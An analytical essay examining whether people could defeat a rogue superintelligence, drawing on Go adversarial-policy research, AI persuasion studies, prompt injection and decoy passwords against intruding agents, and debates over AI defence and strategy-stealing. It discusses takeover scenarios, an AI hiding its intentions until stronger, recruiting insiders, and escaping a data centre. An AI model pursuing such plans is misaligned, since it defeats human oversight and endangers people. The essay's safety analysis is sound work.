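In *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel disputes the assumption that an AI and its human opponents would start from equal positions. He imagines an AI a hundred times smarter than people playing chess with only its king and pawns against a full set of pieces, and says even a casual player like him would beat it. In StarCraft, a strategy video game, he thinks a 30-second head start would probably let the best human players win consistently. A lone AI trying to conquer the Earth would start much further behind, against billions of people who already hold all the territory. Hoel adds that it couldn't even predict next week's weather.

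A reader of Hoel's essay answers the last point by saying that a plan that works whatever happens doesn't require a forecast. The rest of Hoel's argument doesn't depend on prediction. Chess players can see the whole board, so the AI with only a king and pawns would know the full position and still lose. Hoel's argument is therefore about resources, and it would hold even if the AI's world model had no relevant gaps.

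Games in which a chess program gives a person a head start show how large the advantage has to be. In 2016 the program Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, giving him a different small advantage each time, such as an extra pawn. Komodo won one game and drew three. In 2020 it played six games without one of its knights against the grandmaster David Smerdon, who won the match 5–1. On the usual scale a knight is worth 3 points and a pawn 1, while the pieces missing from Hoel's example add up to 31. So a strong player with time to think needs much less than Hoel's head start to beat a program that no human could beat on equal terms.

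The result also depends on the opponent and on how much time the players have. Adapted versions of another program, Leela Chess Zero, have since beaten grandmasters in fast games despite starting without a knight. An ordinary chess program assumes its opponent will find the best reply, so in a lost position it rates every move as bad and may choose one that makes the opponent's task easy. A program adapted for such games keeps the position complicated and sets problems that people tend to get wrong.

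A planner in a good position can play safely and ignore its opponent's psychology, but one in a losing position has to count on its opponent's mistakes, so it helps to know which mistakes people make. Gaps in a rogue AI's understanding of people would therefore matter most while it was still weak.

Hoel's argument depends mainly on how weak the AI would be, and he assumes a single agent with almost nothing. Another reader objects that people might voluntarily hand over decisions to AI until they could no longer manage without it, in which case people would be the side with almost nothing. Even if that didn't happen, a system that understood its position could behave well and wait for a better one. Hoel gives a good reason not to let AI systems acquire power, money and control of infrastructure, but his argument is little reassurance once they have them.

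### Influence without prediction

A system that started with few resources could try to get more by persuading people. The best recent experiments suggest that it would not need a detailed understanding of each person, which simulations of individuals often lack. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people to rate their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged typed messages with either an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes and rated the proposal again. The table gives the average shift that each group of human persuaders achieved, compared with a chat about something unrelated, and how much further the AI models moved opinion.

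| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for cash prizes. In their coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. In a separate test, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence on average, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

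The AI models succeeded by giving people large amounts of information quickly, rather than through unusual insight into individuals. In the policy experiments, all the models had instructions to persuade by giving information. A typical AI message had 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to messages of about the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted most of the differences in persuasiveness between groups, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

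This is a robust plan applied to people. The same approach gave the AI an advantage on all ten topics and a clear advantage in 45 of the 49 subgroups that Hackenburg and colleagues examined. The AI didn't need to know in advance which argument would work on a given person, because with about 37 claims in a conversation it could offer many arguments, any of which might work.

But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. The participants had also signed up for paid studies and risked at most £1. Persuading a stranger in a survey to think better of a policy is much easier than persuading an engineer to betray her employer, and her colleagues could talk to her afterwards. A short-lived effect might still be enough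 if the system only needed someone to open a door that night.

Numbers would help the system here as much as they hurt it in the 100-step plan. Suppose that only one engineer in a hundred could be talked into helping. If the system approached 100 of them, the chance that at least one agreed would be

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

The planner would not need to predict which potential helper would agree. But if it contacts them one at a time, and each has a 1% chance of helping and a 2% chance of reporting the approach, the chance that one helps before any of them reports it falls to about 32%. If each has a 20% chance of reporting it, that chance falls to about 5%.

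## Systematic errors that people can exploit

Although a hostile system can often succeed without predicting people, people trying to beat it may need to predict what it will do, because the weaker side in a contest usually has to rely on its opponent's mistakes. For example, letting the machine room overheat is a good plan only if the staff know the system will dismiss the temperature reading. Yudkowsky's idea of relative efficiency implies that people would not have this kind of knowledge about a capable enough system.

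### Mistakes that nobody can predict

A system is efficient relative to you, within some domain, if it never makes a real error that you can systematically predict. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* explains that such a system can still be wrong. A superintelligence might not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but you shouldn't expect to know that its estimate is 10% too high. If you could infer that, the system could follow the same reasoning and correct the estimate.

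Let *Y* be the true number, *Ŷ* the system's estimate and *I* everything you know. The idea then amounts to

$$E[Y - \hat{Y} \mid I] = 0$$

so as far as you can tell, the estimate is as likely to need raising as lowering, on average. Arbital compares this to the share prices of large companies. They often turn out to be wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably say which of them will rise by 10% over the next month.

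A system's plans are efficient relative to you if its strategy is at least as good, for its own purposes, as any you can think of. If you believe you have found a better one, either the system won't do what you expected, your strategy has a flaw, or the system's strategy is better than it looks. An ordinary player should think about a chess program's moves this way. But Arbital accepts that no known system has this property relative to all of humanity, except in very limited domains such as noughts and crosses. Large companies certainly don't have it, since their share prices often jump when they dismiss chief executives whose failings many investors had recognised for years.

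The claim that share prices are efficient concerns predictions from public information, and someone who has seen a company's unpublished accounts may well know that its price is too high. Similarly, if the technician knows that the system is unaware of her breaker, she can predict that it will overestimate its chance of success, however well it reasons. Relative efficiency is therefore more plausible as the claim that people could not spot errors of judgement, meaning errors that the system could have avoided with the information it had.

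A commenter on Arbital tries to prove this claim. An AI that knew it had a bias would correct it, and a superintelligence is by definition better than people at predicting its own remaining errors. So it would already have corrected any error that people could predict. The argument is valid, but it depends almost entirely on the definition. It doesn't show whether a system far better than people at a task would also be better than people at finding its own mistakes in that task.

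The If Anyone Builds It website, a companion to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is equally dismissive of exploitable weaknesses. It calls it "Hollywood logic" to imagine that a superintelligence must have a critical flaw, such as a lack of creativity or an inability to understand love. That seems right about flaws of this sort, but the best-documented flaw in a superhuman system is nothing like them, and nobody guessed it by thinking about what machines lack.

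### A ring of stones

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19 × 19 grid, each trying to control more of the board. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. A player captures an opponent's group, removing it from the board, by filling the last empty crossing it touches. Both players can see everything, so a blunder comes from bad judgement rather than missing information.

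KataGo is a Go program far stronger than any person. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained other programs for the sole purpose of beating it. Their best adversarial policy, a way of playing trained to make one particular opponent blunder, uses what they call a cyclic attack:

1. The adversary places a small group of stones where KataGo can easily surround it, so the group looks doomed.
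2. KataGo surrounds the small group with stones that eventually join up into a ring.
3. The adversary slowly builds a second wall around the outside of the ring. KataGo ignores many of these moves because it is already strong in that part of the board.
4. The adversary fills the last empty crossings that the ring touches and captures it. The ring is usually large enough to decide the game.

In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before the tenth move. The adversary began its small group on move 20, and from move 74 it spent more than a hundred moves on the outer wall. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with simple moves that a player with only a few months' experience might have found. In these games KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until very late, often until one move before the capture.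 *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, points out that the game may have been beyond saving for many moves by then.

KataGo combines a neural network that evaluates positions with a search through possible continuations. The number of visits is roughly how many positions it examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, it is already much stronger than the best human players.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games played | Games the adversary won |
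|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

These results also give a minimum for KataGo's exploitability. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as -1, as in matching pennies, and the players have each colour equally often, the value of the game is 0. The best possible adversary would gain at least as much per game as this one:

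$$\text{exploitability} \ge 2(0.973) - 1 \approx 0.95$$

The maximum is 1, so at 4,096 visits KataGo is close to being as exploitable as a program can be.

The adversary plays badly. It lost to one of the researchers, a novice, and ranked as a beginner after more than 2,300 games against the public on a Go server. KataGo beats professionals, who would easily beat the adversary, yet the adversary beats KataGo. Anyone who had applied Arbital's rule to these games would have wrongly assumed that KataGo had a good reason for leaving its ring undefended, although the rule works well for nearly every other move KataGo makes.

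More search reduces this weakness but doesn't remove it. KataGo's search follows a sequence of moves and then uses the network to evaluate the final position. The search can find a capture that happens within the sequence, but if the capture comes later, KataGo depends on the network, which misjudges rings. Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost at about 1,600 visits and found its last chance to save each one. With 500,000 visits, it chose a correct move in eight of the ten. But an adversary trained against deeper searches learned to set its traps further ahead, with about 8.4 moves between the last chance and the capture instead of 6.4. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits, even a billion visits didn't produce the right move.

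The network's error is specific to rings. Wang and colleagues found positions in which changing the colour of one stone broke the ring and dramatically changed KataGo's evaluation, even though the real situation was almost unchanged. David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that programs like it have trouble judging ring-shaped groups, which are normally very rare. KataGo learned by playing against itself, so its opponent in training misjudged rings in the same way and was unlikely to exploit the mistake.

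People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on the server, a version of KataGo that other people had set up. He had no help from a computer during play. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, which would let a professional beat practically anybody. Other players have since used the attack against several leading Go programs.

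### Three attempts at a repair

Wang and colleagues' first successful attack was much easier to stop. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules that KataGo used, an area doesn't count for a player if it contains any enemy stones, even ones that are bound to die. The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones elsewhere. KataGo, playing without search, predicted that it would win by about 135 points on average and passed. The adversary then passed too and won by about 86. Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,600 test games. But when they repeated the adversary's training against the repaired program, they found the cyclic attack.

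No simple rule like this protects rings. Wu instead trained KataGo to handle the attack. From December 2022, about one in 1,250 of its training games started with a cyclic attack already under way. One of the resulting versions won all 50 of its games against the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of its games against that version at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

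*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was Wu's practice positions. The second was nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and a new adversary then trained against KataGo. The third was a Go program built around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's, to check whether the network's design caused the weakness. The table gives the results with newly trained adversaries.

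| Defence | New attack | Visits per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | Modified ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Elongated ring | 512 | 81% |
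| Nine rounds of training | Elongated ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring in a crowded position | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack exploits the rule against returning the board to an earlier position, and it doesn't need a ring. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then needs to capture one back, but the rule forbids it, so a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead survives. KataGo's network receives a signal marking moves that this rule forbids, and giving up the two stones would have been pointless even without the rule. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman from 64 visits, so it was well above human level at 512 visits, where it lost 91% of these games. It made the mistake less often with more search.

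In each of nine rounds of training, KataGo learned to beat the adversary it had practised against, and usually all the earlier ones, if it could search at least a little. A new adversary could then beat it with a slightly different ring. To a person these rings are nearly the same and equally easy to defend against, but what KataGo learned about one didn't carry over reliably to the next, apparently because it had learned individual cases without learning the idea that connects them.

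Still, the defences helped. The elongated ring almost stopped working against the version that had trained for nine rounds when that version used 4,096 visits. At the same number of visits, the original adversary had won about 97% of its games against the undefended program. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing, and they think that training against enough different attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely. The obstacle was finding those attacks, which took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them.

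### KataGo in 2026

Since those tests, KataGo's developers have released networks based on transformers, in the summer of 2026. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that the new networks misread complicated fights less often. That doesn't show whether they judge rings correctly. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues built misjudged them, though it was a much weaker program. Go Magic's undated interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* lists circular groups among the things that Go programs still struggle with.

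In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone head start. According to Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」…囲碁世界1位の申真諝九段、1敗の後に2連勝で逆転* (2026), Shin had put his chance of winning at about 10%. The version of AlphaGo that defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 would reportedly need a three-stone head start for an even game with today's KataGo.

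Shin seems to have won by playing well, without luring the program into a ring. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* puts his head start at about 18 points. In the second game, KataGo began an intricate standard sequence in which one mistake can badly damage a player's position, but Shin followed it for more than 50 moves without an error. This settled a quarter of the board and left less room for complications. He later cut a large group of KataGo's stones in two and won by 4.5 points.

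Shin did point to one predictable habit in The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). He said KataGo doesn't take desperate risks even when it is behind. That would help any opponent who started ahead, as it would against an ordinary chess program. But after months of studying the program, Shin said he still couldn't be confident of beating it consistently with two stones.

Knowing about one systematic error evidently helped Pelrine far more against KataGo than much greater skill helped Shin. Shin, the best player in the world, needed two extra stones to win two games out of three. Pelrine, a much weaker player, could give away nine stones and still win. The comparison is rough, because Pelrine faced an older version of KataGo that someone else had configured.

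### What it took to find the error

Enthusiasts and professionals had been playing against KataGo and studying its analysis since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either of the weaknesses they found. Their computer search found the cyclic attack after the equivalent of about 2,223 days (roughly six years) of work on one graphics processor, spread across many processors. This was only 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

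The search also needed a copy of KataGo, because the adversary looked ahead before each move and used KataGo's network to predict how KataGo would reply. The adversary learned only from its own moves, so it did not learn to imitate KataGo. A new adversary would have lost every game against the finished program, so the researchers started it against weaker, earlier versions and moved it to stronger ones as it improved. They could do this because KataGo's developers publish every version.

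The copy didn't learn from its losses to a ring, so it had the same blind spot in every game, and the adversary could practise until it succeeded reliably. Pelrine didn't need a copy during his games, though he needed the record of what the search had found.

People could have some of these advantages against a rogue AI. Its developer would probably still have a copy of the original model, and perhaps earlier versions. If 1,000 processors could share the work perfectly, a search as large as the one against KataGo would take a little over two days. Researchers could also test an attack on the copy without alerting the escaped system, which would make it much easier to find out in secret whether a blind spot exists.

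The real system may no longer match the copy, though. An adversary trained against one early version of KataGo didn't do well against later ones. The strongest adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs, although people who understood its strategy could adapt it to both. An AI that retrained itself after escaping might therefore lose the error that researchers had found, or acquire others that they couldn't find.

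A more serious problem is the lack of a realistic way to practise. A computer can play a game of Go quickly and use a simple rule to decide who has won, but nobody can simulate a data centre full of staff, or a government's response to a cyberattack, accurately enough to repeat the contest until something works. Researchers could still test a narrower question on the copy, such as how it responds to a rising temperature reading. But they would have to guess which questions to ask, and nobody had guessed that they should test KataGo on rings of stones.

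### Whether a general system would share the flaw

A person who lost two rings of stones in a row would work out what had happened and start looking for them. Novices can learn to defend against the attack from a short explanation, but KataGo can't learn from explanations and changes only when its developers change its training. A general system could remember its last defeat and read Wang and colleagues' account of the attack. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that keep updating while an attacker is still searching for a weakness, but they didn't test any.

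This is a strong reason to expect that people could not beat a superintelligence a thousand times with the same trick, but a weaker reason to expect that they couldn't beat it once. To change its approach during a contest, the system first has to detect that it is losing. KataGo rated its chances highest when it was in most danger, because the blind spot that lost it the ring of stones also distorted that estimate. A general system might make the same kind of error if it used the same faulty assumption to judge both its plan and the plan's progress.

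Independent checks would make this less likely. A simple program could count the empty crossings next to each group and report when the ring was running out of them. A system that wrongly dismissed a temperature reading might still detect that its processors had slowed down and its fans were running at full speed. Nearly all of KataGo's judgement came from one network with one kind of experience, whereas a general system would probably have many sources of evidence. An attack would have to mislead it about all of them, or finish before it had compared them.

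With enough computing power, the system could also look for its own errors by training adversaries against copies of itself, as Tseng and colleagues did with KataGo. It would have a strong motive to do so. Their nine rounds of training suggest that this would remove the errors people could find most easily but leave others in place. A superintelligence might well find a better method, but KataGo, despite its great skill at Go, did not spot a mistake that a beginner could see.

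It is unclear how far results about Go apply to other systems. Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be an unusually easy setting in which to build a robust system, because an opponent can only place a stone or pass, the program's only purpose is to beat opponents, and it is far stronger than people. If developers can't remove a known flaw there, they will probably find it harder in open-ended settings. Wang and colleagues allow that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and suggest that the training methods behind the best poker and Stratego programs might produce fewer weaknesses. Both views could be right. A general system in an open-ended world would have more opportunities to go wrong, but its errors would also be harder for people to find by trial.

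The relevant systems may also fall well short of superintelligence. A critic in the Arbital discussion says that efficiency is sufficient for many of the effects people care about but necessary for almost none. A defender of the idea concedes in reply that arguments often don't need so strong an assumption. An AI could therefore be capable enough to do great harm and still make errors that people could predict. Exploiting those errors would be most realistic with such an AI, particularly if the developer had a copy and time to study it.

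Even then, exploiting such errors would be uncertain protection. The best attack on the May 2024 version of KataGo worked in 56% of games at high search. The attackers had a copy of the program, exact rules and as much practice as their resources allowed. If people had only one chance against a rogue AI, an equally reliable attack would have a 44% chance of failing. They would probably also have had less practice.

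### Agents that read what they find

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads files, runs commands and chooses its next action. It receives instructions and information as text, and it sometimes confuses the two. A prompt injection is text that exploits this confusion to make the agent follow an order in something it was only meant to read. Criminals can hide one in a web page to attack someone's assistant, and defenders can use one against an intruding agent.

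If an agent has broken into the data centre's network, the staff could put a file where no employee has reason to look, with text that might lead the agent to stop or reveal itself. This would exploit bad judgement, as the ring does, and the staff could test the text beforehand on widely available models. But the intruder's developers can test their agent against similar text, and a later model may ignore wording that worked on an earlier one. A system that has learned to distrust instructions in files would not obey these, and it might infer from the file that the staff were expecting an intruder.

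Decoys depend less on the agent's mistakes. Staff could leave false passwords around the network that raise an alarm when used. An agent that tries every password it finds will soon set one off. Trying every password is a systematic error only if the agent fails to consider that some may be decoys, and a cleverer agent would consider this.

But allowing for decoys doesn't tell the agent which passwords are real. Suppose that a working password is worth 10 to it, that raising the alarm costs it 100, and that a fraction *f* of the passwords are false. If it can't tell them apart, trying one is worthwhile only when

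$$10(1-f) > 100f, \quad \text{or} \quad f < \tfrac{1}{11}$$

If more than about 9% of the passwords are decoys, an agent that reasons perfectly won't use any of them, including the ones that work. The staff can then protect their real passwords without finding any flaw in the agent's reasoning. They have to make the decoys look genuine and keep the list of decoys where the agent can't read it.

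## The case for defending with AI

Decoys protect a network only if somebody notices when an intruder uses one and reacts before the intruder has moved on. The staff could give both jobs to a defending AI, whose main advantage is speed. If an intruding agent takes one action a second and a person needs a minute to judge whether an action is suspicious, watching one copy of the agent would take 60 people, and watching a thousand copies would take 60,000. If a defending AI judges actions as fast as the intruder takes them, one copy can watch one copy of the intruder, all night if necessary. The defending AI could also look for the intruder's systematic errors, the way a computer search found KataGo's weakness.

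The technician's breaker works only once, and only if the rogue AI hasn't found out about it. A defending AI that misses one action may catch the next. Suppose a hostile plan includes ten steps that leave traces, and the defending AI notices each with a probability of only 20%. The chance that it notices at least one is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%$$

This assumes that the defending AI's misses are independent. If it always overlooks a certain type of action, an intruder that uses only that type could take all ten steps undetected. Noticing an intruder is also easier than removing it. Still, this kind of defence doesn't depend on a gap in the rogue AI's knowledge. The rogue AI could know exactly which system was guarding the network and still be unable to get past it.

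### Good AI against bad AI

In an interview with TIME, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, called the claim that AI could threaten humanity's existence "preposterous". In Perrigo's *Scrutinizing Meta's top AI scientist*, LeCun said that AI systems would have no drive to dominate, because building in such a drive would be stupid and nobody would buy the result. Perrigo asked what would happen if someone who wanted to dominate gave an AI that goal. LeCun replied, "it's my good AI against your bad AI", and predicted "smarter, good AIs taking them down", as police and armies do with people.

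Perrigo objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which they would lose if anyone could download a powerful open-source AI. LeCun answered that anyone in the United States can buy a gun.

The comparison with the police supports a weaker claim than LeCun's. Police officers usually catch armed robbers because they have greater numbers, radios, courts and a public that mostly wants to help, not because they are smarter. Defending AIs might have similar advantages, but LeCun assumes that they would also be smarter. If everyone can download the same model, a criminal's copy will be as smart as a police officer's.

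LeCun said in Seoul that AI advances gradually across many fields, so an AI with superhuman powers cannot suddenly appear and rule humanity (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). If progress is gradual, defenders have more chance to keep up, which partly explains his confidence. He is not worried about human extinction at all (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

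Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, reports that LeCun also blames this year's incidents with rogue agents on leaky sandboxes. A sandbox is a sealed-off environment in which software can run without affecting anything outside it. If he is right, better sandboxes would have prevented these incidents. But somebody has to find the leaks before the agents do, and the people who built those sandboxes evidently hadn't.

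### Buterin's answer to a takeover scenario

Buterin makes a more detailed case in *My response to AI 2027*. *AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its worse ending, an AI called Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities in 2030, lets them quietly infect almost everyone, and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Buterin accepts the scenario's pace of progress for the sake of argument and asks what would happen if both sides had advanced AI. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

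He guesses that better air could reduce the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, that immediate test results could reduce it by another factor of 3 because infected people would quarantine, and that a modest boost to the immune system could add a factor of 1.5. Let *R₀* be the number of people that one infected person infects on average when nobody is immune. With all three measures, the number becomes

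$$R = \frac{R_0}{4 \times 3 \times 1.5} = \frac{R_0}{18}$$

Estimates of *R₀* for measles usually range from 12 to 18. If it is 15, *R* is about 0.83, so 100 cases lead to 83 more, which lead to 69, and the outbreak dies out. But these factors are guesses, and they assume that nearly everybody has the equipment. The designer of a weapon could also aim for a higher *R₀*, or release the weapon in so many places that it hardly needed to spread.

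Buterin says that a full biological war with an AI would still be "extremely dangerous", but that a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already had a powerful position. Suppose an AI values complete control at 100, its present position at 60 and being shut down at 0. It gains from attacking only if its chance of success is above 60%, so a defence that fails half the time could be enough to deter it. An AI that expects its operators to shut it down next week is much harder to deter, because its present position is worth almost nothing to it.

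The countermeasures can work only if physical security is run by local authorities that the leading AI doesn't control, the AI can't hack everybody's defences at once, and it doesn't control information so completely that nobody tries to resist.

Buterin suggests protecting people from manipulation by giving each of them an AI that runs on their own device and is loyal to them. It could be less clever than the persuader, as long as it could help its user see through the persuader's tricks. The AI persuaders that Hackenburg and colleagues tested relied on making dozens of claims quickly. Few people can check that many in a quarter of an hour, but another AI could. Buterin accepts that getting everybody to use such a tool would be very hard, and suggests that it may be enough to reach politicians, civil servants and others who make important decisions.

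Kokotajlo replied in *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* that a country that survived the first strike could still lose. Even if France had a power grid that no AI could hack, it would have to defeat an army of robots and drones built by the world's two largest economies. But he agreed that real events would probably be messier than the scenario.

### Copying the attacker's strategy

Buterin's argument assumes that defenders could do roughly what an attacker could do. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) examines a general version of this idea. An unaligned AI is one that pursues goals other than what its users want. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that would gain them a similar amount of flexible influence.

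Size here means a share of the world's resources. Influence is flexible if people can decide later what to do with it, which matters because they don't yet know what they want in the long run. Stealing a strategy means copying it. For example, if an unaligned AI makes money by trading stocks, an aligned AI can trade the same way and pay the profits to its owners.

Christiano considers a world in which unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and people control 99%. One might hope that people would then end up with at least 99% of the universe's resources. He bases this hope on Jessica Taylor's proof in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*.

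In Taylor's game, *n* players each choose an action and then receive shares that add up to 1. The shares may depend on a fact *x* about the world that nobody knows. The game is symmetric, so a player's share depends on what the players do and not on who they are. Suppose that the unaligned AI controls one player in every 100. People can divide the other 99% into 99 groups of the same size as the AI's group, and have each group independently choose its actions in the way the AI does. By symmetry, all 100 groups have the same expected share *s*, so

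$$100s = 1, \quad \text{or} \quad s = 1\%$$

and people can expect 99%. More generally, a coalition with at least (*k* - 1)/*k* of the players can secure at least that fraction of the total, for any whole number *k* above 1.

This holds whatever *x* is, so people don't need private facts or better forecasts, but they do need to know the AI's strategy. Taylor notes that a small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. She also calls it a major problem that whether an action is good depends on the circumstances of whoever takes it. The rogue AI in the data centre might gain a lot by taking over the building's control software, but a group with no access to the building can't. It would have to find an equivalent move in its own situation, and Taylor says it isn't obvious how.

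A commenter points out that small majorities may get less than their proportional share. Suppose five players start with 20% each, and each picks red or blue. Each player in the larger group then gives 10 percentage points to each player in the smaller one. If two players agree to pick different colours, they end up with at least 50% between them, so the other three, who are 60% of the players, get at most half.

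On the other hand, a real majority can stop a minority from doing something bad, as Christiano says, and not just copy it. If people and aligned AIs really controlled 99% of the world's resources, they could probably find the rogue AI's computers and switch them off. One reader of his post agreed that people would probably keep their 99%, but wondered how they would get it. The reader worried about situations in which nobody had solved alignment and people deployed unaligned AIs anyway, and he expected those AIs to gain most of the resources.

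### Where copying fails

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, and thinks unsolved alignment is the most important. If every smart AI wanted to fill the universe with paperclips, building a really smart AI would work very well for someone who wanted paperclips and terribly for everyone else.

Other failures could occur even if people had aligned AI. An AI that doesn't care about human life can threaten to release an engineered plague, and people can't make the same threat. Christiano adds that the advantage could go the other way, because machines depend on complicated infrastructure. He also imagines agents with 1% of the resources threatening to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The agents with the other 99% can't do the same because they want the world to survive. He has no firm view on how serious this problem is.

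An aligned AI may also be only as secure as its user's mind. If it does whatever Paul wants, an enemy can redirect it by changing what Paul wants. Paul could protect himself by talking to almost nobody, but he might not be willing to.

Some strategies produce influence that isn't flexible. Christiano's example is a parliament with obscure rules, in which a clever manoeuvre advances one set of values but has no equivalent for another. A group that wants to keep its options open then has no manoeuvre to copy. It could push for fairer rules, but Christiano is unsure whether that would work.

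People also care about things other than long-run influence. If the unaligned AI invests all of its 1% in the future and people invest only a tenth of their 99%, the AI's share of the investment is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 99 \times 0.1} \approx 9\%$$

Christiano thinks of this as a one-time loss, which the majority might partly recover by taxing savers.

He concludes that the assumption is close enough to the truth for people to act on, though it isn't really true. Of the 23 readers who recorded a probability that the approximation is good enough, only four went above 50%, and the median was 28%. These readers were a small group of volunteers from one forum, and we can't tell from their estimates which of the failures worried them.

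### An AI that respects its user's mistakes

Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's approach, raised a further objection in the comments. Christiano wanted aligned AIs to be corrigible, meaning roughly that they leave people in control and able to correct them. But people make mistakes, and Dai argued that an AI that respected those mistakes would do much worse than one that understood its user's goals and pursued them with superhuman skill. Unaligned AIs could exploit the mistakes. For example, people who fail to understand a subtle strategy can hardly tell their AI to copy it.

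Christiano replied that he imagined the AI deferring to broad instructions, such as to acquire flexible influence that the user could later use to get what they want, rather than ones as narrow as "Start a car company, I hear those are profitable". The AI would choose the means, guided by an even smarter AI's judgement of which resources were valuable, so it could know as much about those resources as an unaligned AI did. He also said that the AI should follow the preferences its user would have after reflection.

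Dai answered that Christiano had previously described much narrower preferences, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. He suspected Christiano was using narrow preferences to argue that the AI was safe and broad ones to argue that it was competitive. Christiano said the narrow examples came from methods for training the system and did not describe the finished AI. Another commenter, Issa, was still puzzled, since what people want now can differ greatly from what they would want after reflection.

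Christiano's reply shows how a corrigible AI could compete with an unaligned one, but the closer it comes to matching its rival, the less its user can check what it does. For example, the defending AI might want to disconnect the data centre at once, while the technician wants to keep it online until morning for its customers. If the AI obeys her, the rogue AI has all night to copy itself abroad. If it instead disconnects the data centre because it predicts that she would agree after reflection, she has to trust that prediction.

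### Trust, capability, time and permission

For AI defence to work, the defending AI has to be trustworthy and nearly as capable as the attacker. People also have to deploy it in time and allow it to act. Suppose each of these has an 80% chance of happening if the ones before it do. The chance of all four is

$$0.8^4 \approx 41\%$$

Kokotajlo doubts the first condition. In his scenario's worse ending, people never discover how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so nobody has a loyal AI to run on their device. Another commenter, Eli Lifland, thinks it matters more whether people can learn to evaluate an AI's alignment. If they could, they would at least know which systems to keep away from their defences.

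How much capability a defender lacks depends on the speed of progress as well as on how far behind it is. Buterin told 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives careers advice, that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same. If growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. The worst case is a sudden leap that the leader can use at once to find all the other improvements before anybody else. If capability doubles every *d* months, a defender that is *m* months behind has this fraction of the leader's capability:

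$$2^{-m/d}$$

If AI capability doubles every six months, a defender six months behind the leader is half as capable. If it doubles every month, the same delay leaves the defender one sixty-fourth as capable. LeCun's claim that good AIs would win therefore depends heavily on his claim that progress is gradual.

Kokotajlo expects very fast progress and thinks a defender six months behind would probably lose. He would be more hopeful if several companies were within three months of the leader, but he expects the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to set a company back by more than that. Tom Davidson replied that an AI takeover and the spread of physical defences would both take years, so six months should not matter much. Who is right may depend on the attack, because six months matters less against an AI that has to build factories first than against one that only needs to copy itself to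 other computers.

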